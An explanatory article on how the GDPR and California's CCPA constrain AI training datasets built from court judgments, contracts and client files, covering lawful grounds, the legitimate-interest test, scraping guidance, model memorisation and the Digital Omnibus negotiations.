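# How the GDPR and California's privacy law limit AI training datasets built from legal and personal data

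## What the two laws regulate and what legal documents contain

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. It matters to artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on very large collections of text, much of which names people. Legal text is an extreme case, because judgments, contracts and lawyers' files deal with the affairs of particular people and usually identify them. Anyone who trains or tests a model on such documents must comply with the privacy law that covers the work.

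Suppose a university laboratory in an EU country and a company in California each want 100,000 judgments, 20,000 contracts and 5,000 client files to train and test a model for legal work. The two organisations would start from very different legal positions.

### The GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, replaced a 1995 directive and has applied directly in every member state since 25 May 2018. It protects personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A number, a location or a few facts about someone's economic or social position can be enough to identify them, even without a name. "Processing" covers nearly everything one can do with such data, including collecting, storing, altering, passing on and erasing them. A laboratory that builds a training dataset from court judgments therefore starts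 processing personal data when it downloads the first judgment, before it trains any model, and it is still processing them when it removes the names.

Most duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The laboratory is the controller of its collection, and a cloud company that stores the files for it is a processor. A law firm that supplies client files is also a controller because it gathered them for its own purposes. It has to justify handing them over.

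The GDPR applies to the laboratory because the university is established in the EU, regardless of where the servers are. It applies to the Californian company only if the company has an establishment in the EU, or if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour there.

Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority to enforce the law. These authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidelines. An authority can demand information, inspect premises, ban processing, order erasure and impose fines. For breaches of the basic principles, including processing without a lawful ground, the maximum fine is €20 million or, for an undertaking, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The maximum is half as high for breaches of more administrative duties, such as record-keeping. If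 the university is a public body, national law determines whether the authority can fine it at all. The authority can still ban processing and order erasure, and for a dataset that took three years to build, that is probably a greater threat than a fine.

The people in the documents can themselves complain to a supervisory authority, sue the controller or processor, and claim compensation for material or non-material damage. Supervisory authorities have no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity, but this exemption does not cover a laboratory that copies a court's judgments.

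On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Negotiations were still under way in late 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) highlights the proposed changes within the GDPR's existing articles.

### The CCPA

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) began as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018), which the governor approved on 28 June 2018. It took effect on 1 January 2020. Enforcement started that July, according to the timeline in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Consumer Privacy Act*. In November 2020, voters passed Proposition 24, which amended the law and created a dedicated regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The rights that Proposition 24 added took effect on 1 January 2023.

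The CCPA covers fewer organisations than the GDPR. According to the California Attorney General's public guide, *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, updated in August 2026, the law applies to for-profit businesses that do business in the state and meet at least one of three tests. They must have high revenue, buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 Californian residents or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling such information. The law firm Orrick (2024) reported that the revenue threshold would rise from $25 million to $26.625 million in January 2025, under an inflation adjustment made every two years. The company in the example is assumed to exceed this threshold. A start-up with less revenue could still come under the law by buying files on enough Californians. The law generally doesn't cover non-profit organisations or government agencies,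 so the same laboratory at a public university in California would usually have no CCPA duties.

Only California residents have rights under the Act. They can ask a business what information it has about them, have it correct errors, and have it delete information it collected from them. They can also tell the business to stop selling their information or sharing it for targeted advertising, and to limit its use of their sensitive information.

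Both the agency and the Attorney General enforce the law. The California Civil Code's *Administrative Enforcement* section sets a base maximum fine of $2,500 for each violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or involves someone the business knows is under 16. Orrick put the inflation-adjusted maximums for 2025 at $2,663 and $7,988. If the agency counted one ordinary violation for each of 5,000 clients, the maximum total would be about $13.3 million. The agency can also order the business to stop the violation under section 1798.199.55 of the Code. Private lawsuits are possible only after certain data breaches.

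Actual penalties in California have been in the low millions of dollars. The ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million over allegations that its app gave people no way to opt out of the sale of their information, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026), dated 29 October. The California Privacy Protection Agency then announced two more fines, in *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) on 10 November and *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) a week later.

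### Permission first, or objection afterwards

The Lyft case shows how the Californian law usually applies. The complaint was that customers could not opt out of the sale of their information, and nobody had to show that Lyft lacked a legal ground for holding it. Under the GDPR, Lyft would first have needed such a ground. Article 6 allows processing only on one of six grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the legitimate interest of the controller or another party (examined in the next section). Without one of these, the laboratory may not even collect the documents, whether or not anyone objects.

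Consent is one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows personal data to be processed, but writers on machine learning have sometimes treated it as always required. Soh (2021), in *Building Legal Datasets*, an early guide to lawful data collection of every kind, overstated the GDPR's requirements by writing that data protection laws "most centrally" require informed consent. The difference matters greatly for court records, because no laboratory could find everyone mentioned in 100,000 judgments and ask for their consent.

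The CCPA has no list of grounds. A business may generally collect personal information if it gives notice, and it must then honour people's requests. The definition of personal information excludes much publicly available material, including government records, as the section on California explains. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require each use to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. That purpose must match what the person would reasonably expect or be compatible with the context of collection; otherwise the business needs consent. The regulations give the example of a cloud storage service that uses customers' information to develop unrelated facial recognition, where the link between the two purposes is weak. Someone who uploads a lease to the Californian company's review tool expects a review of the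 lease. Whether they also expect the company to train its next model on it depends partly on how clearly the company explained this beforehand.

### Four principles that shape a dataset

Even with a lawful ground for using the documents, the laboratory must follow the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR throughout. The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it follows them.

Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. A law firm that obtained a medical report to prove an injury claim cannot assume that AI training is a compatible use. The rule is relaxed for scientific research, subject to safeguards. Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires. For example, training a model to recognise termination clauses in leases does not require the tenant's bank account number.

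The accuracy principle requires the controller to take reasonable steps to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. This is difficult with court records, because a faithful copy of a conviction can mislead once an appeal court has quashed it. Under the storage limitation principle, the controller must keep people identifiable for no longer than necessary, though research may justify longer storage. Once the laboratory has a working copy without names, it needs a reason to keep the originals.

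Soh expresses the effect of such rules as an optimisation problem. The developer looks for the model H with the highest performance score g(H, y), where y stands for the correct answers, but may use only a dataset D within D_legal, the data that the law allows. The restriction does not reduce performance if the task involves no personal data (Soh's example is detecting cats) or if the best possible dataset is lawful, and it can improve performance if it keeps out noise. An improvement is plausible for some legal text, since a party's name rarely bears on whether a contract term is valid, but much less plausible for client files, where the private facts are often central.

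### Who appears in the documents

The following extract is invented. Bold marks direct identifiers, each of which is enough to single out a person, and italics mark quasi-identifiers, which single out a person only in combination.

> **Case 217/24.** The claimant, **Ilse Marant**, *born in 1979*, was *the only pharmacist at Torvik hospital*. The hospital dismissed her on *14 March 2023*, after *eleven weeks of sick leave for depression*. Her psychiatrist, **Dr Pavel Oren**, gave evidence, as did *a former colleague with a 2021 conviction for theft*. The claimant has *a son aged nine*. Judge: **R. Halloran**. For the claimant: **A. Weiss**.

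Six people appear in this short passage, two of them unnamed. Deleting everything in bold would not protect Marant, because Torvik hospital had only one pharmacist. Her neighbours could then also recognise the son. The case number is in bold because it may lead to the full judgment in a court register. Marant's depression is health data, which the GDPR restricts more tightly than ordinary personal data, and the colleague's conviction comes under separate restrictions. The judge and the lawyer appear only because of their jobs, but the definition of personal data also covers people at work. At six people per judgment, the 100,000 judgments would contain 600,000 mentions of people, with some people appearing many times.

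Contracts usually reveal less personal data, and the amount depends on the type. A supply agreement between two companies may contain only the directors' names and signatures and an email address for notices. Information about the companies is not personal data, because the GDPR protects human beings. An employment contract gives a salary and a home address, and a loan agreement may name a relative of the borrower as guarantor. California once exempted much information about employees and business contacts, but those exemptions expired at the end of 2022, according to the California Attorney General.

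Client files are the smallest part of the project and the most revealing. A file from a custody dispute might hold emails between the parents, school reports, bank statements, a psychologist's assessment of the child and the lawyer's notes on the weak points of the case. Unlike the client, the other parent, the child and the witnesses did not choose the lawyer, and they may have no idea what the file contains. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages count as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient. A company that obtains an old file from a law firm was not the intended recipient of the messages in it, so their contents count as sensitive.

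### How a model uses text, and what it retains

A language model is a program that uses a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters, to predict text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the actual next tokens more probable. The project's 125,000 documents would be a small addition to a general pretraining collection, but the laboratory could also continue pretraining an existing model on legal text alone.

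Fine-tuning comes afterwards and needs far less material. The developer trains the model further on examples of a specific task, such as judgments paired with good summaries, or contract clauses labelled by type. In evaluation, the developer gives the model documents it did not see in training and compares its answers with the correct ones, without changing the model's parameters. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests that other researchers can reuse. Evaluation can still harm the people in the documents, because the tester has to hold the text, and publishing a benchmark usually means publishing the documents.

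Another problem is that a model can memorise passages from its training text and sometimes reproduce them. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023), a survey of the early research, illustrates this with a prompt that gives a person's name and ends with "my phone number and address are", which the model completes with the real details. By 2023, researchers had extracted about 600 memorised examples from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model.

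The survey also formally defines a sequence s of N tokens as extractable from a model h if there is some prompt c for which s is the most probable continuation of that length, or s = argmax h(s′ | c), taken over all sequences s′ of N tokens. Checking every possible continuation is impractical, so researchers draw passages from the training data, give the model the beginning of each, and count how often it produces the next stretch exactly. For the invented judgment, the prompt might end at "The claimant, Ilse Marant, born in 1979, was", and the model would fail the privacy test if it then named her post at Torvik hospital word for word. Exact matching misses some leaks, because a model that gave the same facts with altered spacing or in another language would pass.

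Some memorisation is useful. A legal model should know the wording of a statute, and Neel and Chang describe theoretical work in which a model has to memorise some rare examples to predict well. This is a problem for privacy because a dispute such as Marant's is also a rare example. Duplicated data are also among the risk factors in the survey, and a case that passes through three courts can put the same name and facts into the collection three times.

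## Choosing a GDPR ground for collecting text and training on it

### When the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU

A Californian company with no presence or customers in Europe could probably download a French court's judgments without coming under the GDPR. The law would apply only if the company had an establishment in the EU, offered goods or services to people there, or monitored their behaviour, so the company should check for these before collecting anything.

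Under Article 3(1), the processing must take place "in the context of the activities" of the establishment, which can be any stable arrangement through which an organisation does real work, whatever its legal form. If the company opened a Dublin office to adapt its product to European law, the GDPR would cover training that product on servers in Oregon. Even a sales office can be enough. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled, under the older directive, that Google's advertising subsidiary in Spain brought the American search engine within EU law, because the advertising made the search engine profitable.

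Article 3(2) contains the rules on offers and monitoring. A website is not an offer to Europeans merely because they can open it, though prices in euros or references to European customers would suggest one. The company could still argue that the rule on offers protects only the people who receive the offer, such as a lawyer in Lyon who subscribes to its tool, and not the litigants named in the training data. The wording gives this argument some support, but relying on it for a project would be risky.

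Monitoring usually means tracking people to profile them or predict what they will do. Several European authorities have applied the GDPR on this basis to Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of faces and sold police forces a tool for searching them. A product that compiled each litigant's court history would also be close to monitoring, but downloading judgments once to teach a model legal language is much further from it. From here on, we assume that the Californian company has opened its Dublin office and that the GDPR applies.

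### Published text is still personal data

The GDPR has no general exemption for text that anyone can read online. The Court of Justice rejected such an exemption in 2008, in a dispute over a Finnish company that copied people's incomes from public tax records and sent them out by text message. The court reasoned that a general exception for published information would deprive the law of most of its effect. The case arose under the directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR's definition of personal data is no narrower.

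The company must still justify its processing when the information has been published, but publication can help its case because it affects what people can expect others to do with their information.

### Why consent fails, and what is left

Two EDPB documents contain the most detailed guidance on choosing a ground. The EDPB (2024) adopted Opinion 28/2024, on AI models, on 17 December 2024 in answer to questions from the Irish supervisory authority. On 7 July 2026 it adopted a draft of *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. Scraping is the automated extraction of text from websites. No final version of the guidelines had appeared by early December, so the details may change. The draft covers only private organisations that take data from outside sources, so it applies directly to the company's scraping of court websites but not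 to a public university or to a law firm's use of its own files.

None of the six grounds in Article 6 ranks above the others. The EDPB considers consent very unlikely to work for scraping, even though it looks like the most respectful choice, because the scraper has no relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot find them. Even if half of the 600,000 mentions of people in the judgments were repeats, finding and asking each person would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes per person, or about 30 years for one full-time employee. People could also withdraw their consent after the training. The dataset would probably be skewed as well, because someone whom a judge found to have lied has little reason to agree.

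According to the EDPB, posting something on an open web page is not consent to AI training, and neither is a website's failure to block scrapers.

Three other grounds are easier to rule out. The company has no contract with the litigants that requires it to train a model on their cases, no law obliges it to do so, and the training is not necessary to protect anyone's life. The public-interest ground requires a basis in EU or national law, which a public university may have if a statute makes research one of its tasks. This may be the laboratory's best option, because Article 6 bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interest when they perform their tasks. A private university or a company will normally have to rely on legitimate interest.

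### The three-part test

A controller can rely on legitimate interest only if it meets three conditions. The controller or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. The controller should assess these conditions before processing begins and keep a written record of the assessment.

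Collecting text, training a model and running the model for customers may be separate activities with separate purposes. The EDPB expects the controller to describe the purpose at each stage in some detail, including the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether the controller plans to use it internally, sell it or do research with it.

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational assistant and detecting fraud. "Building a tool that summarises employment judgments for lawyers" would probably pass, while "exploring future uses of AI" is too vague to weigh against anything. A commercial interest can qualify, as the Court of Justice accepted in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis federation that had sold its members' details to sponsors. On lawfulness,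 the EDPB mentions intellectual property infringement as one possible problem, so a developer who illegally copied a publisher's case-law database might fail this test.

To meet the **necessity** test, the controller must show that the processing will serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would do so. If a model built without personal data would achieve the same result, using personal data is unnecessary. The controller must also justify the volume of data, for example by explaining why it needs 100,000 judgments rather than 20,000.

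It is less clear how good the alternative has to be. The EDPB asks whether it would work "just as effectively", but a footnote quotes a looser standard from Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the Court of Justice. He wrote in a 2008 case on a German register of foreign residents that an alternative need only "perform adequately". Suppose that a model trained on the original judgments scores 89% on a summarising test, and one trained on judgments with placeholders for names scores 88%. The names are arguably necessary under the first standard but plainly unnecessary under the second. Authorities will probably apply the first, which the EDPB repeats in its 2026 draft. Even so, one percentage point would be a weak reason in the balancing test for exposing hundreds of thousands of people.

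In the balancing test, the controller weighs its interest against the effects on the people in the data. The EDPB considers the kind of data, how the controller processes them, and what consequences the processing may have. Processing financial or location data can seriously affect people, even though these are not special category data, which need an additional exception. Effects on children and other vulnerable people weigh more heavily. Scale also matters, both in the number of people and in the amount of information about each of them.

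People's reasonable expectations are especially important. In the EDPB's view, mentioning AI in a privacy policy does not by itself make training foreseeable. Other relevant factors are whether people published the information themselves, have any link with the controller, and know that the information is online. Many litigants probably do not know that the judgments in their cases are online.

If the balance goes against the controller, it can add safeguards and weigh the interests again. Only measures beyond what the GDPR already requires count, so leaving out bank account numbers that the model does not need would not, because that is ordinary data minimisation. The EDPB's suggestions include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, waiting between collecting the data and using them, letting anyone opt out without giving a reason, and accepting reports that a model has reproduced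 someone's data. It considers fake names particularly suitable for language models, because the real names may not matter for training.

Two examples in the 2026 draft show how much safeguards can affect whether an organisation can rely on legitimate interest. An organisation that collects public voice recordings to sell a voice generator, with no extra protection for the data and no limits on misuse, cannot. A developer of a text model generally can if it uses only open sources where people have clearly made the content public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorisation, restricts harmful outputs, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. Court judgments don't fully fit the second example because courts publish them, not the people they describe.

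### Scraping websites and buying ready-made datasets

Many websites use a robots.txt file to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Others use a CAPTCHA, a small task meant to keep robots out. In 2024 the EDPB said that respecting such signals might help a scraper in the balancing test. Its 2026 draft instead lists this among the steps that controllers should take before collection to comply with data minimisation. If the final version keeps this, respecting robots.txt will be a minimum step that does little to help a company in the balancing test. Ignoring the file will also make it harder to argue that people could expect the scraping, because people who know that a site forbids scraping do not expect it to happen.

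The same list includes precise collection criteria, an inventory of the data, and the exclusion of whole sources that typically contain data on minors or other sensitive information. The company would therefore choose courts, years and subjects in advance instead of following every link on a court's website, and it could leave out family courts entirely. The EDPB also suggests not scraping personal data from open sites where people could not reasonably know that their data are accessible, such as a directory where anyone can look up a person's name and address. An online court register that lists the parties' names may raise the same concern.

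During and after collection, the developer should filter out data in a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers. Regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, make this easy to automate. For example, a pattern that matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits can remove most American social security numbers. These filters are much less effective on judgments than on customer records, because judgments can identify people through descriptions with no fixed format, such as "the only pharmacist at Torvik hospital".

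A company that buys a ready-made dataset does not scrape the data itself, but it still needs a GDPR ground for using it. The EDPB treats the scraper and the AI developer in this case as, in principle, separate controllers, each responsible for its own processing. If the developer instead hires a firm to scrape according to its documented instructions, that firm may be only a processor, and the developer is then responsible for the collection too. If the two decide together what to collect and why, they share responsibility.

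The buyer should therefore ask where the text came from, which pages the seller excluded, and whether an authority or court has found the collection unlawful. The EDPB recommends similar checks for organisations that acquire a finished model, and there seems to be little reason for a buyer of training data to do less. If the company gets this wrong, it may be ordered to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible and a wider order is proportionate, the order may cover the whole dataset or even the model. These consequences also depend on whether the finished model itself contains personal data, which a later section on release discusses.

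### Telling people and honouring their objections

Under Article 14, a controller that obtains data from someone other than the person concerned must notify that person within a reasonable period, and within a month at the latest. The notice must cover the purpose, the ground, the source and the person's rights, among other things. A controller does not have to send individual notices if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

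The EDPB judges whether the effort of informing people is disproportionate by comparing it with the effect on them of not knowing. It considers the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards, and assesses the dataset as a whole. In one example, a developer collects posts going back 20 years from thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, and may publish a general notice instead of informing each person. In another, the developer collects recent messages from a closed group of 5,000 people and has their names and email addresses, so it must write to each of them. The 100,000 judgments are more like the first case, since judgments rarely give an address for the parties. The project's 5,000 client files look much more like the second.

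The EU legislator created this exception particularly for research, and the EDPB warns other controllers not to rely on it routinely, so the company has a weaker claim to it than the laboratory. Both would have to publish the same information on their websites anyway. The notice should identify the sources as precisely as possible, and the EDPB considers it good practice to add a searchable list of scraped web addresses and the dates of collection. A buyer of a scraped dataset should also tell people how to contact the original scraper.

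When a controller relies on legitimate interest to process someone's data, that person can object under Article 21 for reasons relating to their own situation. The controller must then stop, unless it shows that it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests or that it needs the data for legal claims. Marant could explain that her new colleagues do not know about her depression, and the company would struggle to give a compelling reason for training its model on her court judgment in particular.

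The right to object is most useful before training, because, as the EDPB acknowledges, developers cannot easily remove personal data from a trained model. That is a good reason to publish the notice first and train some weeks later. Letting people opt out without giving a reason would also spare the company from assessing thousands of personal explanations. To honour an objection the next time it scrapes the court's website, the company needs a record of which document to skip. Keeping only the case number would reveal less than keeping a list of names.

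After removing the names, a controller that no longer needs to identify people does not have to keep identifying details just to answer their requests. This exemption covers the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access and erasure, but not the right to object. The company should therefore invite people to send their case number so that it can find the right judgment.

### How authorities and courts have applied the test

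On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a request by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW to stop Meta from training AI models on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta had announced that it would use adult users' public posts from 27 May unless the users objected.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI. They found no equally effective alternative, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can anonymise completely and reliably. When balancing Meta's interest against users' rights, they took into account that search engines could already find the posts. Meta had also announced its plans well in advance, left out identifiers such as names and email addresses, and allowed users to object or make their posts private. The Irish authority, which supervises Meta, asked it to pause the plan in 2024 and let it proceed in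 2025 after Meta changed its notices, objection form and safeguards.

This helps AI developers, but the court decided in urgent proceedings after only a summary examination. The case is also easier than one about court judgments, because Facebook users chose to publish their posts and could hide them again, whereas Marant had no control over the publication of her dismissal case.

The Italian data protection authority was much stricter with OpenAI, temporarily blocking ChatGPT in spring 2023 and announcing a €15 million fine in December 2024. Among other failings, it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground and had not informed people properly. The authority also passed material to its Irish counterpart, because OpenAI had meanwhile set up its European headquarters in Ireland. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome annulled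 the fine in March 2026.

After the annulment, the Italian decision is weak authority that training without consent is unlawful. It still shows why a developer should write its assessment before training starts, since the regulator objected partly to the timing. Neither case settles whether a developer's interests outweigh those of people who never used its service and did not publish the text themselves.

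### The test for 100,000 judgments

The following invented assessment is for the Californian company, which plans to scrape 100,000 judgments in civil and employment cases from official court websites in three EU countries.

The company's interest is to develop and sell a tool that finds relevant judgments and summarises them for lawyers. That interest is specific enough to assess, and it is lawful if the company also complies with copyright and the courts' terms. The product is already in development, so the interest is not speculative.

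The company needs evidence that the data is necessary. It could train trial versions on 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 judgments and compare their summaries. If the results stop improving at 50,000, the second half of the collection is unnecessary. It could also use a small sample to compare training on real names with training on placeholders. The tool has to learn how courts reason about dismissal during sick leave, and the claimant's name probably does not matter for that. Invented judgments would be even less intrusive, but they may not teach the model how real courts write and argue. The company can reasonably conclude that it needs real judgments but can replace the names in them.

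The balance is harder:

| Factor | Facts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Pay, debts, family conflicts, health, misconduct | Strongly against the company |
| Publication | Anyone can read the judgments, but the courts published them | Slightly in its favour |
| Relationship | The company has no contact with the people named | Against |
| Expectations | Judges and lawyers expect professional readers; a claimant from 2009 did not expect AI training | In its favour for professionals, against for parties and witnesses |
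| Scale | About 600,000 mentions of people | Against |
| Possible harm | An employer types in a name and the model reveals an illness | Strongly against, although unlikely if the names are gone |
| Benefit | Faster and perhaps cheaper legal research | In its favour |

If the company trained on the raw text of judgments, it would probably lose a challenge to its GDPR ground. Courts publish judgments so that the public can scrutinise the courts and learn the law. A research tool serves a related purpose, but that purpose does not require a commercial model to retain information about which people were ill or in debt.

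Suppose instead that the company replaces the names of parties and witnesses, excludes cases involving children, removes duplicates and respects the courts' robots.txt files. It also publishes a clear notice, waits two months before training, accepts every objection and tests the model for memorised passages. It cannot count all of this as mitigation, because the necessity test already requires it to replace the names. The waiting period and the unconditional opt-out do count. With these measures the balance probably favours the company, depending on how well it replaces the names. Software that found 99% of the 600,000 mentions would still leave 6,000 in place.

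For judgments like Marant's, which mention illness or convictions, the company would have to pass the test and also satisfy the separate rules in the next section.

### The dispute over an AI rule in the Digital Omnibus

To make this assessment more predictable, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. Under this article, a controller could treat developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest, subject to safeguards including data minimisation and an unconditional right to object.

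Agence Europe (2026) reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported Article 88c in their February 2026 opinion, provided that it came with safeguards. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary from ztfr.eu, notes that the article reached the Council of the EU's working text before member governments rejected it. Their second compromise draft, dated 15 April, dropped the article.

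The Council Presidency, which chairs the negotiations, gave its reasons two days later in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026). It said the article would add no legal certainty because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest. Several governments also objected to a rule for one technology in a law meant to apply to all technologies. They feared that singling out one ground would discourage controllers from working out which ground fitted. The Presidency added that an unconditional right to object might be technically difficult to honour in AI systems.

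The article returned after Ireland took over the Council Presidency in July. On 21 September, *KI* (2026), from noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation led by the activist Max Schrems, published a leaked Irish draft. It also reported that Germany wanted to go further and restrict people's rights to information, correction and deletion. On 21 October, the governments agreed on a negotiating position that renumbered the article as 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) paraphrases the article as allowing controllers to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f).

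Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb said Germany supported the AI rule. Both accounts may be right, because the vote covered the whole package and the German objections Rudl describes concerned the cookie rules.

In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the result a "digital expropriation". Noyb reads the article as an automatic assumption that an AI company's interest prevails, even over people who were never its customers and over messages they wrote decades ago. The Council had added references to the right to object and to the controller's duty to take suitable measures, but noyb points out that both already apply. It also expects large American companies, which hold far more data than their European competitors, to benefit most. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the civil society network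 European Digital Rights (EDRi), makes the argument more cautiously, warning that a special rule could create a presumption in favour of large-scale reuse. EDRi had welcomed other parts of the Council's first draft, particularly the decision to keep the definition of personal data.

Supporters of Article 88c consider the existing law too uncertain. Developers often rely on legitimate interest already, but KIberblick notes that this has been legally contested, and the article would write it into the statute. Barczentewicz, who writes about competition and data law, criticised the Council's earlier drafts in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) for leaving more interpretation to regulators whose strict readings had, in his view, made reform necessary. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, had recommended adopting Article 88c. The Irish minister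 Thomas Byrne defended the Council's wider package as a way to cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* read the Commission's version of the article as settling only the first step of the test and leaving the balance open, because the controller would still have to prove necessity and show that people's interests did not prevail. The Council's version also refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains those conditions, so noyb's reading seems too strong. But its worry has some basis, because a court that found the interests evenly balanced might take the express mention of AI as a sign of what the legislator wanted.

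For the company's 100,000 judgments, this would shorten the first step, which was never the difficult one. The company would still have to explain why it needs real names and what happens to people like Marant. The Council's version would give those people less than the Commission's in one respect, because it replaces the unconditional right to object with the ordinary one, which depends on a person's own situation. According to ztfr.eu, either right is largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data.

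The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026, which largely kept the existing safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members then proposed on the GDPR and electronic privacy alone. In June the campaign group Liberties thought that Parliament might be more willing than the Council to reduce protections. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and only after that can Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate a final text. A company that starts collecting judgments this winter must therefore justify its work under the current GDPR.

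## Handling sensitive data and criminal records, and using the research rules

Legal documents contain a lot of health data and criminal records, and the GDPR sets extra conditions for using either. A lawful ground under Article 6 is enough to use a director's signature on a supply agreement, but using information about Ilse Marant's depression or her former colleague's theft conviction must also meet those extra conditions.

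### Sensitive facts are often what the case is about

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Anyone who processes these special categories of data needs one of ten exceptions as well as an Article 6 ground.

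Courts write about sensitive personal matters because the outcome depends on them. A judge cannot assess compensation for an injury without describing the injury. An asylum decision has to explain why the applicant fears persecution, which usually means stating their religion, ethnic group, political views or sexual orientation. Family judgments discuss parents' mental health and addictions, and employment judgments discuss sick leave and union activity.

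The special categories also include facts from which a reader can deduce something sensitive. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online, and held that naming a spouse or partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a judgment about unpaid rent contains special category data if it mentions that the two male tenants are married.

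Under Article 10, an organisation may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. The Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In 2019 it held that information about a prosecution counts even if the court never establishes that the person committed the offence, and in 2021 it applied the article to Latvian drivers' penalty points. Leaving out criminal court judgments would remove only part of the problem, because the colleague's conviction appears in an employment judgment.

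### Why most exceptions fail

Five of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) have little to do with building datasets. They cover duties under employment and social security law, emergencies in which someone cannot consent, the membership records of bodies such as churches and political parties, health care, and public health.

Getting explicit consent from the people named in 100,000 judgments is as impractical as getting ordinary consent. It is more realistic for client files, since a law firm knows its clients. But a mother in a custody case can't consent on the father's behalf to the use of his psychological assessment.

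Another exception allows processing that is necessary for legal claims or for the work of the courts. It lets Marant's lawyer hold her medical records and the judge discuss them. The laboratory is not pursuing a claim when it trains a model, and neither is a law firm when it hands over an old file.

The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" probably does not cover most published judgments. Under *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft adopted on 15 April by the EDPB, the body of EU data protection authorities, the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the information available to the general public. A photograph that a friend posts does not normally meet this test, and a judgment that a court posts is in much the same position. Marant sued to challenge her dismissal, and publicity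 for her illness was a side effect. Even if she later described her depression in a newspaper interview, her psychiatrist's evidence would remain protected because, as the EDPB notes, disclosing one piece of sensitive information does not make other information in the same category public.

The remaining exceptions, for substantial public interest and for research, both depend on an EU or national law that covers the processing, so a company cannot rely on its own view that better legal software benefits the public.

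None of these exceptions applies to Article 10. A convicted person's consent is not enough by itself, because the article requires official control or legal authorisation. According to the EDPB, a private organisation needs explicit authorisation in law or a decision by a supervisory authority.

### Sensitive data collected by accident

Anyone who scrapes the web and follows these rules strictly would have to know what every page contained before downloading it. Search engine operators once faced the same problem. In *GC and Others* (2019), four people in France wanted Google to remove certain links from the results for their names. One link led to a report of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children.

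The Court of Justice held that the prohibitions on sensitive and criminal data apply to a search engine, but only within its operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google had to examine a link when the person concerned asked it to, but did not have to inspect the whole web in advance.

In its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB accepts that this reasoning can extend to AI training, under four conditions:

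- The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
- The sensitive data are incidental and residual, so the controller did not intend to collect them and some slipped through despite its precautions.
- It is difficult or impossible to assess whether the material includes sensitive data, and so to avoid collecting them.
- The controller does what it can to prevent the data from spreading.

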